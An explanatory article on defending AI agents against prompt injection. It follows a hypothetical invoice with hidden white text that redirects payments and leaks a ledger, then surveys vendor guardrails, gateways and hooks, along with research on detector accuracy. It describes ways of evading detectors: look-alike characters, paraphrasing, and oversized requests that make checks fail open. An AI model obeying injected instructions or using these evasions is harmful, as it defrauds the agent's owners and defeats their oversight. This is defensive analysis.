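# Securing an AI agent's pipeline, from incoming content to released output

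## How an AI agent handles text, and where an attacker can enter

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools (a search function, an email client, a bank's payment interface), receive the results and choose the next step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and much of that work involves text that outsiders wrote. An outsider can put instructions into an email or a web page, and the model may carry them out as though the agent's owner had given them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It is the main target of the checks that vendors now sell for agents, and no known method makes a language model immune to it.

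A company might use an agent to handle its accounts payable. The agent reads emails from suppliers, retrieves their contracts and keeps notes on each supplier from month to month. It gives part of the task, checking each invoice against the contract, to another agent, called a sub-agent. The main agent pays through a bank tool and writes the replies.

### From an email to a payment

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the basic cycle of the company's coding agent. The software puts the user's input into a textual prompt and sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response, a step called inference. If the response requests a tool, the software runs the tool and queries the model again with the result. Anthropic's *Agent loop* documents the same cycle for Claude Code. The inference boundary consists of the points where content enters or leaves the model while it runs.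 An attacker who cannot interfere with the model's training has to attack at these points.

The accounts-payable agent's cycle begins when an email arrives with an invoice attached. The software extracts the invoice's text, fetches the supplier's contract from a document store and loads the agent's notes on that supplier. It then assembles the prompt from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, the clerk's request to process today's invoices, the notes, the contract and the email. The context is all the text and images that the software gives the model for one step.

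The model responds with text proposing an action, such as a call to the bank tool with a payee and an amount. Ordinary software has to turn that text into a call before any money can move. Action authorisation is the decision, made before the call runs, on whether to allow the action for this user and this task. Some agents ask a person, some apply written rules, and some run whatever the model proposes. After the call runs, its result is added to the context and the model proposes the next action. For example, the agent might send the invoice to the sub-agent on one pass, read the verdict on the next and pay on the one after.

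The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and requests no more tools. As OpenAI points out, that message is only part of the output, because the tool calls also make changes along the way; a coding agent's main output is often the code. The accounts-payable agent makes a payment, updates a note and emails the supplier. Output release, the point where generated content reaches a person, a screen, another program or the network, therefore happens several times in one task.

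Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of this loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

The model *f* draws its next action *a* from a probability distribution that depends on the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* and the memory *M*. The trajectory contains every action so far and the observation that followed each one. The memory, in this notation, holds the system prompt as well as saved notes. The trajectory grows with every step, so a hostile sentence in the third observation is still there when the model chooses its tenth action, unless the software has removed it. If the agent copies that sentence into its notes, the sentence can influence tasks that begin weeks later.

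### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. The company's instructions and the supplier's invoice sit in the same sequence. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, calls for an unambiguous separation between system instructions and other inputs, and notes that developers often use special control tokens for this. But control tokens are part of the same sequence, and the model has no separate channel that only the owner can write to. Training can teach a model to give less weight to text that follows a "data" marker, which makes attacks harder, but that text can still affect the model's output.

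Prompt injection exploits that gap. In the direct form, the user types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text where the agent will read it, and the user becomes the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built on GPT-4 for the study. When Bing's sidebar read a web page for a user, instructions on the page influenced the model even if the user could not see them. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They also foresaw attacks on agents, in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and emails it out.

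The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" that September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which a sentence submitted for translation overrode the model's instructions. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term four months earlier, on 13 May 2022.

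### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program inserts a visitor's input directly into a string of SQL, an attacker can type characters that close the data field and start a new command, such as one that deletes a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command.

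In 2022 Willison hoped for parameterised prompts, a way to call a model with the instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in others. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injection through the input field still worked. The model did not preserve the separation that the interface provided. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

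In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect the same kind of fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injected text, training the model to prioritise instructions and marking the data are all attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

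David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He argues that designers therefore have to limit what a confused model can do, above all with safeguards outside the model that restrict its actions. Where the remaining risk is too high, he thinks they should not use a language model.

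David C's argument is strong against any claim that a filter or a better-worded prompt removes the problem, but it applies less to the system as a whole. If the bank's own software blocks payments to any account that a human has not approved, the block holds whatever the model outputs. Some researchers have also designed agents in which the software around the model restores the separation of commands from data, and David C himself points to such designs. He worries that companies are building language models into their applications before protecting them, much as they did with databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites already depended on databases and few had protected them.

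### Measuring attacks and defences

If the risk can only be reduced, the size of the reduction matters. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Even a low rate can be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 1% chance of success, a hundred malicious invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Detectors are classifiers or models that score content as malicious or harmless, and their false positive rate is the share of harmless items they flag. A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 20 of every 2,000 honest emails. Task utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly.

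The three numbers should be read together, because an agent that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero. A low rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten models and found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

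Debenedetti and colleagues built the AgentDojo test suite for these measurements, and researchers still use it widely. It simulates four workplaces (email and calendar, Slack, travel booking and banking) and pairs each user task with each attacker's goal for that workplace. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 goals, which gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the suite now has over 900 combinations. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The suite places the injected text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and fixed code then inspects the simulated accounts to see what happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because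 an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The 2024 test measures utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The results showed why utility needs to be measured alongside attack success. A detector that halted the agent at every alarm greatly reduced attack success, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent failed at much of its ordinary work. The models tested are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest only.

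An attack's success rate also depends on where the text enters. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models and put the same injected text either in a tool's result or in its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 8.8% of cases through the result and 74.6% through the description, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was more vulnerable through the result was less vulnerable through the description. For the median model, the usual test through tool results came within 1.4 percentage points of the higher of the two rates, but it would have badly misled a buyer who chose Gemini-3-Flash for its low score.

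### An invoice with hidden text

Suppose one of the invoices contains a few lines of white text on a white background. A clerk who opens the file sees an ordinary bill, but the software that extracts the text passes every line to the agent. The hidden lines are instructions to change the supplier's bank account and email the company's ledger to an outside address.

The request about the bank account is harder to recognise. Suppliers do change banks and announce it by email, so an honest message could contain nearly the same words. With this difficulty in mind, Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection as a case where the agent follows an instruction from a source without the authority to give it, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A supplier has no authority to ask for the ledger, and sending it does not help pay invoices. But a change of account looks like part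 of the task, so recognising the attack depends on knowing where the request came from, and the wording of the invoice is poor evidence of that.

The table follows the hidden text through the agent on the assumption that nothing stops it.

| Stage | What happens | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Content arrives | The agent reads the invoice, hidden lines included | A way in that takes only an email to the company |
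| Retrieval and memory | The agent writes the "new" account into its notes on the supplier | Persistence: the false note comes back with next month's invoice |
| Prompt assembly | The hidden lines join the company's instructions in one context | Influence over every later step of the task |
| Tool calls | The model proposes to edit the supplier's record and open the ledger | A say in which tools run, and with what payee, amount or recipient |
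| Delegation | The sub-agent reads the same invoice and reports that the new account is correct | An endorsement from one of the company's own components |
| Action authorisation | The software checks whether the agent may edit supplier records, and it may | The use of the agent's permissions |
| Execution | The record changes, and the confirmation returns to the context | The next payment, and a context in which the new account looks settled |
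| Output release | The agent sends its emails | The ledger |

Google identifies risks at many of the same places, including attacks that persist through memory and data leaks through web addresses or image links. Tools give an attacker another way in, because a third party may have written a tool's description or the data it returns.

Most of these gains do the company no harm at first. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates enablers, such as persistence and extra privileges, from outcomes, such as data theft and fraud. The false note in the supplier's file is an enabler. It can stay there for a month before it redirects a payment, and by then the email that planted it may be long deleted.

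The two thefts also depend on different capabilities of the agent. The attacker can steal the ledger because one agent reads strangers' text, has access to private data and can send messages out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison tells people who assemble their own tools to avoid this combination entirely. If the company removed the agent's outgoing email and its other routes to the network, the attacker couldn't get the ledger out. The payment would still go to the wrong account, because for that the attacker needs only the supplier's record and the bank tool.

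## What security vendors sell and where their products sit

A security product can check only the text and actions that pass through the place where a company installs it. In the accounts-payable agent, a product that checks prompts on their way to the model may catch the invoice's hidden lines. A product in front of the bank tool receives a payee and an amount. Agent Security Index (2026), a directory of such products, listed 102 tools on 20 November 2026. Those that inspect a running agent can sit in six places, and some vendors cover several. The position also affects what happens when a check breaks or times out. A check fails open if the agent carries on without it, and fails closed if the agent stops.

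| Position | What the product sees | What it misses | Delay | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning API that the application calls | Whatever the application sends, which can include user identity, session history and tool arguments | Anything the developer leaves out, and any step without a call | One network round trip per check | The application's code decides |
| Library inside the agent's code | Any data the program holds | Every agent whose developers have not installed it | Small for a local rule, larger if the check calls a model | The library's settings and the code around it decide |
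| Gateway before the model | Prompts, responses and the tool calls that the model proposes | Tool traffic on other routes, and often the person behind the application | One check or more per model call | The gateway's settings decide; if the whole gateway is down, the agent loses its model |
| Gateway before the tools | Tool names, arguments and results, and the user if the gateway handles sign-in | Most of the conversation that led to the call | One check per tool call | The gateway's settings decide; if the whole gateway is down, the agent loses its tools |
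| Software on the employee's machine | Local files, commands and programs, and the logged-in user | Agents that run in the cloud | One check per prompt or action | The settings decide, and defaults differ |
| Hook offered by the model developer | The conversation, the user's identity, tool calls and results | System prompts, and every other developer's models | One round trip before the model runs, and another before tools run | The customer's setting decides |

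A product in any of these positions may not have access to the model's reasoning, because the developer of a hosted model chooses how much of it to reveal. The product therefore usually has to rely on the agent's visible text and proposed actions.

### Checks that the application calls

Check Point sells a scanning API called AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard. According to Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint*, the application sends an interaction's messages and tool calls, and the service returns a flag that is true if any detector in the customer's policy found a threat. The service doesn't block anything, so the application's developer has to write the code that stops an action, such as a payment, when the flag is true. In Detect mode the flag is always false, so that customers can monitor detections before they start blocking.

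The service accepts only text and screens each message according to its role. It screens the user's text as input, the model's text as output, tool results as untrusted content and proposed tool calls as the agent's actions. It treats system messages as trusted and does not screen them. If the developer of the accounts-payable agent loads supplier notes into the system message, the service won't screen a planted false account number that came from an earlier invoice. The service also screens only the last interaction, on the assumption that earlier calls covered the rest, so an application that calls it once at the end of a twenty-step task leaves most of the tool results unchecked.

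Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends that a chat application call the guardrail once, after the model responds and before anything reaches the user or another system. An agent needs a call at every step, because it may use a tool long before it gives a final answer. Customers can also screen the input before it reaches the model, which adds delay, or while the model is running, which avoids most of that delay but checks only the input.

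A library runs the check inside the agent's process, so the developer can pass it any information the program has, such as which clerk made the request and which contract the agent retrieved. Faults in the program can also affect the check. According to Mend's *Error handling*, when a check in the company's library crashes, the request continues by default, and the result records that the check failed to run but reports no violation. A missing dependency or a mistyped model name could therefore disable a check for weeks unless the developer's code looks for that record.

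### Gateways

A gateway lets a security team cover many applications without changing the code of each one. Coverage depends on which message formats the gateway can pass to the scanner. LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to different models, can send traffic to Check Point's service, and LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* lists the gaps in coverage. In a test of version 1.110.3, a request whose only flagged text was in its "instructions" field reached the model provider. The check on non-streamed replies reads one common format but not the native formats of OpenAI's Responses interface or Anthropic's Messages interface. LiteLLM has not verified coverage of messages between agents or tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

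Default settings narrow the coverage further. The *ai-lakera-guard* plugin for Apache APISIX, another gateway, scans only the prompt unless an administrator changes the setting to include the model's output. Bifrost, a gateway that can screen output, holds a streamed response until it is complete and screens it once, so the user sees none of it until then. Check Point also warns that gateways can raise false alarms if they cannot separate the user's text from the developer's instructions, because the most common form of attack is text that looks like system instructions.

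A gateway between the agent and its tools checks actions instead of prompts. Obsidian Security launched one for MCP traffic on 10 November 2026. According to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture* (2026), it identifies the user, keeps the application's access token away from the agent and checks each tool call against the customer's policies. Such a gateway could refuse a payment requested on behalf of a clerk who isn't authorized to make it. The supplier's changed bank account is harder to catch unless another component records where the new number came from and passes that to the gateway.

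### Software on the employee's machine

Coding agents often run on a developer's laptop, where a network gateway cannot monitor the files they read or the commands they run. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian combines the company's existing sensor, which monitors programs on a computer, with inspection of network traffic and hooks in agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. A hook is a point at which the agent's software runs external code, for example before a command. Palo Alto Networks also uses hooks for Prisma AIRS, its AI security product. The company's *Securing the AI Frontier* shows Prisma AIRS scanning a user's input to Claude Code, the web pages the agent fetches and its MCP traffic, and stopping the process when it detects a threat.

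*Design Decisions*, by a developer who publishes as cdot65, describes a set of hooks for Prisma AIRS that take about 600 milliseconds for each scan and another 200 to load their code. At that speed, twenty checks would add 16 seconds to a task. The hooks fail open on every kind of error, including a missing configuration file, because cdot65 considers it unacceptable to block a developer's work over an infrastructure problem. A similar plugin, described in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, blocks by default when a scan fails. Both send text to the same scanning service, so a buyer who knows only that a company uses Prisma AIRS cannot tell what happens during an outage.

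The person using the agent may also be able to remove the check. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* warns that an engineer can switch off a Claude Code hook in a project's own settings file. If the engineer's company delivers the hook through centrally managed settings instead, the engineer's settings cannot switch it off.

### Hooks that the model developer runs

On 5 August 2026, Anthropic released a beta feature that puts the check on its own servers. The feature covers Claude Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations, including its chat, coding and office products. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) names Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as vendors whose servers can receive the traffic, and Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS Unified Data Protection for Claude* (2026) announces that company's integration.

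Anthropic's *Inference hooks* explains that when a user submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server that the customer or its vendor operates. The server replies "allow" or "deny", and a denied request never reaches the model. If the model then calls a tool, Anthropic can ask for a second verdict before the tool runs. The tool's result also goes through the first check, because the software has to send it to the model in a new request. Nothing checks the final response before the user sees it.

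In *Claude Enterprise Inference Hooks*, an analysis for a security vendor, Matan Levi (2026) considers the check on tool results the most interesting part. A scanner that reads only what the user types would miss an instruction hidden in a web page or a ticket, but the hook delivers that text for checking before the model acts on it. When Levi wrote in August, the check before inference was the only one. Anthropic has since added a check on tool calls, which is on by default in new configurations.

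Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* specifies what the outside server receives: the user's account identifier and email address where available, a session identifier, the conversation, tool arguments and results, and text extracted from attachments. Anthropic never sends the system prompt, tool definitions, the model's hidden reasoning or raw images. The server therefore cannot inspect an attack inside a picture of an invoice or text injected into a tool's description, a kind of attack to which Sakib and colleagues found some models especially vulnerable. It might still catch the resulting tool call. In that second check, the server receives only the model's latest message and returns one verdict for all the calls in it, so it cannot allow a contract lookup while denying a payment in the same message.

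The server cannot remove a card number from a prompt and let the rest through. A denied message also stays in the conversation, and Anthropic sends the whole conversation each time. A server that scans all of it will therefore keep denying requests until the user edits the message or starts a new conversation.

The customer sets a time limit for verdicts of up to 10 seconds, with 5 as the default. The customer also chooses whether to block a request or let it proceed without inspection when the server fails or answers late. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the default is to let it proceed. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the customer's choice to every request the server would have inspected. If the customer chose to block, its employees cannot use Claude until the server recovers. Anthropic waits ten minutes before it starts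 testing for recovery.

An ordinary configuration mistake can have the same effect as an outage. Conversations with large attachments can produce requests of up to about 10 megabytes, but nginx, a common web server, rejects requests over 1 megabyte unless an administrator raises the limit. Anthropic counts the rejection as a failure, so under the default setting the longest conversations would go through unchecked. An outsider can lengthen a conversation by sending a long document.

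Customers can exempt chosen roles or inspect only a percentage of requests. The hook does not cover organisations that reach Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, so it would not cover the company's accounts-payable agent if that had been built on the API. Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which lets security tools retrieve Claude Enterprise conversations afterwards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic adds 28 security and compliance integrations for Claude* (May 2026) reported the launch of 28 products that use it. These products can support an investigation but cannot stop a payment.

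Other developers let outside products do less, according to Levi. Google and Microsoft let business customers configure filters for their assistants but evaluate the traffic themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI offered no inline control for ChatGPT Enterprise.

### Documented functions and advertised accuracy

The technical documents show what a product receives and what it can do in response, but claims about how well it recognises attacks mostly come from announcements. When it agreed to buy Lakera, Check Point (2025) advertised detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay under 50 milliseconds, but did not identify the attacks or harmless text behind those figures. Check Point is more careful in its technical guidance, where it says that customers typically get false-positive rates below 0.5% at production scale after calibration. About 6,000 representative examples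 are usually enough for that calibration. It also says that its strict default policy will probably flag too much for production use.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% adds up in an agent. If a harmless task involves twenty checks and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of such tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. In practice the errors are probably not independent, since the same odd phrase may return at every step, but the share of tasks interrupted will still be higher than the rate for a single check.

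CrowdStrike, which agreed to buy Pangea in September 2025, claimed that Pangea was "up to 99%" effective against malicious prompts (TechRepublic, *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection*, 2025). That figure is a best case and doesn't show typical effectiveness. Palo Alto Networks (2025) launched Prisma AIRS 2.0 as part of "the industry's most comprehensive AI security platform", a claim about breadth that doesn't address accuracy. Lasso Security, a smaller vendor, says that in its own benchmarks its newest detector takes under five milliseconds to reach a decision on ordinary processors.

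Cisco's AI Defense finds AI systems in a company, attacks models to test them and enforces guardrails from the network. On 28 October 2026 Cisco published the source code of Project Quarry, a rule language and engine for detecting multi-step attacks in records of an agent's activity. Cisco says AI Defense already uses it in production. Outsiders can now inspect and test that component, unlike a closed detector.

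### Purchases and funding

Established security companies have bought many of the specialists. Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced on 28 April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI, completed the purchase on 22 July, and built Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS 2.0, released that October. Check Point announced its agreement with Lakera on 16 September 2025, the same day as CrowdStrike's with Pangea, and closed the deal on 22 October. Greg Otto of CyberScoop also reported F5's purchase of CalypsoAI and Cato Networks' purchase of Aim Security that September. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Portkey, which makes a gateway for AI traffic.

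On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) agreed to buy Fiddler AI, whose software records what agents do and is meant to explain why. CrowdStrike plans to sell the software as Falcon Observe. The same day, CrowdStrike (2026) also agreed to buy Dreadnode, which tests models and agents with more than 100 known attack strategies. CrowdStrike disclosed no prices, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) cites press reports of about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. It also reports that both deals are expected to close by 31 January 2027.

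Investors still funded independent companies in 2026. Fiddler raised $30 million in January, ten months before its sale. On 2 September, HiddenLayer, which scans models and protects running agents, announced $100 million in funding, and Lasso announced $30 million.

The acquisitions suggest that agent security is becoming a feature of larger platforms. Agent Security Index marks 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. A company that already buys firewalls or laptop protection from one of these vendors may soon get prompt scanning under the same contract. Anthropic's hook also benefits large vendors, because customers can point it at the server that already checks their other traffic for data leaks. A buyer gets common policies and one place to look for alarms, but depends more on that vendor's plans. Relying on a small tool carries a similar risk. LLM Guard, an open-source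 set of scanners, stopped receiving maintenance in July 2026.

The deals are weak evidence of how many attacks the products stop. An acquisition price reflects what the buyer expects to earn, and customers may buy a product because an auditor asks for one or because it comes with something they already use. Agent Security Index checks its listings against vendors' sites and other public sources, and its entries for Check Point, CrowdStrike, Cisco, HiddenLayer and Lasso are still marked "Lab: pending".

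## Checking incoming content

A company can check an email, file or web page for hidden instructions before the agent's model reads it, when they have not yet influenced anything. Ordinary software converts the item to text, and a detector scores that text. If an invoice hides an instruction in white text, and that text reaches the agent but not the detector, even a perfect detector will pass the file.

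### From a file to text

A PDF file describes where to draw each character on the page, and in what colour and size. Simple extraction software keeps only the characters, so white text looks like any other text in the output. The detector then receives the hidden lines with no indication that they were hidden. A more thorough parser keeps the formatting and marks text that a person could not see, for example because it matches the background or lies beneath an image. On a web page, the parser also has to check comments, elements hidden by the page's styling and descriptions written for screen readers. An email can contain both a plain and a formatted version of a message, and the two don't have to match.

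The scanner can also render the page as an image, read it with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the extracted text. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious, although legitimate web pages also hide menus until someone opens them.

The scanner then normalises the characters, which means converting different encodings of similar text to one standard form. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. It also includes characters with no width. An attacker can use either to disguise a word that a detector would recognise. Unicode's compatibility normalisation turns decorative letters into plain ones but doesn't change Cyrillic look-alikes, so the scanner needs a separate table for those. Deleting every zero-width character would break Persian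 spelling and many emoji.

Checking text inside images requires OCR or a detector that reads images directly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that used text too faint for a person to notice in a screenshot, and others whose instructions became visible only after software shrank the image. A scanner that reads the original image could miss these instructions, so it should read the image at the size the model will receive.

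Many small detectors accept only 512 tokens at a time, so a 10,000-token contract takes at least twenty passes. Each pass is another chance of a false alarm, but if the detector scans only the opening, an attacker can put the malicious instruction on the last page.

### How a detector produces a score

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reviews open-source detectors and finds three common methods. Some detectors compare the text with handwritten patterns, some measure its similarity to stored attacks, and some use a classifier, usually a small language model trained further on labelled examples. A company can also ask a general-purpose language model whether the text contains an injection.

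To train a classifier, developers collect texts and label each one as an attack or harmless. The classifier gives each text a score *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of an attack. A standard training penalty is −ln *p* for an attack and −ln(1−*p*) for a harmless text, so the penalty is far larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain one. The developers adjust the classifier's weights to reduce the total penalty. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may be the presence of an injected instruction or the vocabulary that attackers happened to use.

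The score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold *t* and flags every text with *p* ≥ *t*. Lowering *t* catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three public detectors so that each flagged 1% of a set of 399 harmless prompts. ProtectAI-v2 then missed 55% of the attacks in the same collection, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 53%, and the smaller version missed 84%. The thresholds were low, between 0.004 and 0.028, because nearly all harmless prompts scored close to zero. Each threshold depended on only about four of the highest-scoring harmless prompts, so a different sample could have changed it.

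### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company processes one million items a day and ten of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, which is much better than the detectors in Biswas's test managed. On an average day it catches 9.5 attacks and flags about 10,000 harmless items. The probability that a flagged item is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.00095$$

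or about one in 1,050. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than forty people working eight-hour days to find nine or ten attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The 0.5% that Check Point advertises as its upper limit would still allow up to 5,000 false alarms a day.

These numbers limit what the company can do with an alarm. Blocking the item is the safest response to a real attack, but blocking 10,000 items a day would hold up many invoices that the company needs to pay. An attacker could also exploit this by adding suspicious words to a message thread that the company needs to process.

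The pipeline can strip out the suspicious passage and pass the rest. This keeps work moving, but the detector has to locate the injection, and most classifiers give one score for a whole block of text. Cutting too little leaves part of the attack in place, and cutting too much might remove a payment condition from a contract. Stripping text that no human reader could see is safer, because the sender almost certainly didn't mean the recipient to rely on it.

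The company can also let the item through with restrictions. The agent might read a flagged invoice but lose the ability to send email or change supplier records until a clerk has looked at it. A false alarm then delays a few tasks. This only works if the agent's software can carry the flag to the point where it runs tools.

### Harmful wording and misplaced instructions

The base-rate example assumes that the detector catches 95% of attacks, whatever their type. Biswas tested how detection rates vary by type of attack, keeping each detector's threshold fixed. On jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules, the three detectors missed 14%, 1% and 8%. Biswas then put instructions inside emails and tables, as an indirect attacker would. Some of these instructions overrode the model's task without any harmful content, for example by making it answer in emoji or another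 language. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard each missed 69% of those, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed 97%.

To find out why, Biswas varied the wording of the instruction and its location separately. The table gives the average score in each combination.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
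| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction inside a supplier's document is more suspicious than the same instruction typed by the user, so an injection detector should score it higher. None of the three detectors did so to any useful degree. Biswas concludes that they respond to harmful content and not to the structure of the attack. This describes the larger Prompt Guard well, but ProtectAI-v2 less so, since it scored harmlessly worded instructions higher than harmful ones when they stood alone. ProtectAI-v2 was weak at detecting instructions surrounded by ordinary text. Its average score fell to 0.007 when Biswas added 600 characters of coherent, ordinary document around an instruction, compared with 0.600 for the same length of neutral padding.

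Changing the threshold did not fix these classifiers. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents, and when Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of them, it missed at least 98% of the embedded attacks. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better as a judge. It missed 80% of the task-overriding attacks at the threshold set on ordinary prompts, but its scores still ranked most attacks above most harmless documents, so a better threshold would help. The judge's weakness is that it follows instructions. When Biswas added a sentence telling it that the content was safe, its miss rate rose from 71% to 81% on a set of about 210 attacks. The same sentence made ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard more likely to flag the content.

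One common remedy is to send borderline cases to a person, but few of the attacks missed in this test were borderline. Their average scores were roughly 0.001 to 0.007. About two in five of the embedded injections changed the behaviour of two small Qwen models, and those that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

Biswas also had a language model paraphrase 91 injections as ordinary prose and kept the version that each detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%. But the softer wording also reduced the injections' success rate against the target model from 38% to 15%. Detectors can therefore make attacks less effective even when they fail to detect them.

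All the embedded attacks in the experiment came from one dataset, half of them were shorter than 20 tokens even with the surrounding document, and the detectors are public models that may differ from what vendors now sell. Despite these limits, the experiment suggests that detectors of this kind would probably miss the invoice's change of bank account.

### Altered characters

A detector can also miss an attack it would normally recognise if the characters are altered. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered the characters of known attacks in twelve ways and sent the results to six detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. The alterations included look-alike letters, zero-width characters and text encoded invisibly inside emoji. For some combinations of alteration and detector,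 every altered attack evaded detection.

The method works because a small classifier breaks an altered word into tokens that were rare in its training data, which lowers its score, while a larger model trained on far more unusual text can often still interpret the word. Hackett and colleagues also ranked words by how much they affected a detector they could inspect, then used the ranking to choose changes that would fool detectors they could not inspect.

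The reported success rates probably overstate the effect of the alterations, because they seem to include attacks that a detector had already missed before they were altered. Several of the researchers work for Mindgard, a security vendor, and the tests cover products as they were by April 2025. Vendors can fix much of this weakness with the normalisation described earlier, so it is the easiest of these weaknesses to repair. A buyer can test a vendor's service by sending it the same known attack with and without altered characters.

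### Thresholds after a model update

Some detectors, called probes, are small classifiers that score a prompt using the numbers inside the agent's own model as it processes the prompt, instead of the text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already produced these numbers, but they depend on the model staying the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a developer replaces the model but leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged.

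They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then swapped in a newer version of the model. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations of update and dataset they tested. In the worst case, when an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the volume in the base-rate example, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. In another case, an update from one instruction-trained Mistral model to the next reduced the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%.

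A common quality test would not have revealed either failure. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and its result barely changed in any of the 18 cases. The update had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, so their order stayed mostly the same even though many scores crossed the fixed threshold.

A simple repair is for the company to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the new model and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this for the nine cases in the first half of their study, and every false positive rate returned to within about 2% of its target. The stored prompts also need protection. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rose so far that the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

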